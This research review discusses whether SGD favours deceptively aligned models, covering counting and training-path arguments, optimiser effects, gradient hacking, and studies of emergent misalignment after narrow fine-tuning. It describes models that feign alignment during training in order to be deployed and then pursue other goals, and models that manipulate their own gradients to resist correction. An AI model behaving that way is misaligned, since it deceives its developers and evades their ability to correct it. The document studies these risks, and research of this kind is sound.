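A model might behave well in training only so that its developers deploy it, after which it could pursue another goal. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, a forum post, argues that SGD favours such models. It distinguishes three kinds of model that pursue the training objective:

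- **Internally aligned** models value the objective for its own sake.
- **Corrigibly aligned** models have a goal that points to their understanding of the objective, so they follow corrections to that understanding.
- **Deceptively aligned** models pursue the objective as a means to some other goal.

The post begins with a counting argument. Very few goals equal the training objective or point to it reliably, while many could give a model strategic reasons to behave well. A model picked at random from those that perform perfectly would therefore probably be deceptive.

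SGD doesn't select models at random, so the post also considers the path of training. Once a proxy goal agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, the benefit of further correction falls by 99%, and correction becomes slow. The model keeps learning about the world, including how training works, and may understand training well enough to deceive before its goal is correct. It would then perform well whatever its goal is, so training would do little to change that goal.

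The post discusses several objections. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from deception, and working out when to defect takes computation. Developers could also search for examples on which the proxy fails, which would maintain strong pressure to correct it. The post argues, however, that such examples would also reward a deceptive model for understanding the objective better.

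Commenters argued that gradient descent favours aligned models over deceptive ones. One pointed out that a model starts training with no goal rather than a wrong one, and would see corrective examples before it had long-term goals or knew that it was in training. Deception requires long-term goals, which training on immediate reward gives the model no incentive to develop. Another thought the outcome depends on whether a goal, an understanding of the objective or general reasoning develops first.

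The counting argument is weak as a claim about SGD, because the number of possible goals does not determine how often training reaches them. The path argument is more relevant, but it depends on the optimiser. Suppose a parameter affects only the 1% of examples on which the goals disagree, and each of these gives it a gradient g. Its average gradient is 0.01g, so SGD corrects it 100 times more slowly than if every example gave it g. RMSprop divides each gradient by a running root-mean-square of recent gradients. With one example per batch, this is about 0.1g, so correction is only 10 times slower. With full batches it is 0.01g, and correction is no slower. Few parameters in a real network are so specialised, but the calculation shows that correction need not slow in proportion to how rare the disagreements are. In CoinRun, making the goals disagree in 2% of levels was enough to correct much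 of the agent's behaviour.

Neither side's main argument involves gradient noise. One possible connection comes from a comment by adamShimi on Wentworth's post. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical strategy in which a model influences its own training updates to protect its goal. If a model did this by making its gradient the same for every example, a bias towards low noise might favour it. This is speculative, since the comment includes no experiment and describes no mechanism by which a model could control its gradients this way.

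### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model gives a closer test of the argument about optimiser bias, because the data and the loss are fixed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code could make it give harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect known as emergent misalignment (described in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter, a very small trainable addition to the weights.

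In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways a model can fit training data made up of bad medical advice: it can give bad advice only on medical questions, or it can become harmful in general. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

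The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that the general solution lowered the training loss more than the narrow one, with a parameter change of smaller norm. Random perturbations of the parameters also did less damage to the general solution. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow model became generally harmful.

These results support the idea that training selects one learned behaviour over another that also performs the task. They are weaker evidence of implicit bias, because the two solutions do not have equal loss. Gradient descent without noise could move from the narrow solution to the general one just by reducing the loss. The return to general misalignment also suggests that no high barrier separates them, at least along the path that training took.

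One commenter on the update suggested that the narrow solution has a higher loss because it must recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it fails to recognise one. For example, suppose the general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If the narrow model does the same for 99% of questions but gives the answers to the other 1% a probability of 0.0001, its average loss is 0.78.

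Robustness to perturbation resembles flatness, so the flatter solution here is the more harmful one. But Soligo and colleagues compared solutions after training and did not test whether noise or flatness caused training to select the general solution. They say their explanation has a weak theoretical basis and has not yet been validated for prediction.

The small size of the adapters does not fully explain the effect either. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that misalignment persisted at high adapter ranks, which restrict training much less, although the results were noisy.

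Other researchers dispute how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to small features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this. After the researchers equalised the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as contested.

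Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Fine-tuning may therefore cause part of this misalignment by undoing earlier safety training rather than by teaching a new goal.

### Varying the optimiser and measuring the goal

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the optimiser, the batch size, β₁ or β₂ and then measures the learned goal. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions, which might indicate a different and safer minimum.

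With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions about harmful behaviour, it was about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small sample. On the larger test, runs with lower training loss tended to be less aligned (the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. They suggest measuring sharpness in future work.

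Minibatch noise would be easiest to isolate in fine-tuning, by comparing minibatch training with full-batch training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues split each batch of 16,384 steps of experience into eight minibatches of 2,048. Using the whole batch in every update would remove the noise from this split but not the noise from the agent's actions.

Such a test would also need many runs, because the seed alone can change an agent's preference. If 20% of agents learned the wrong goal under one setting and 40% under another, reliably detecting the difference would take about 80 runs under each setting. At the 30 GPU-hours per run that Langosco and colleagues report, the comparison would take about 4,800 GPU-hours.
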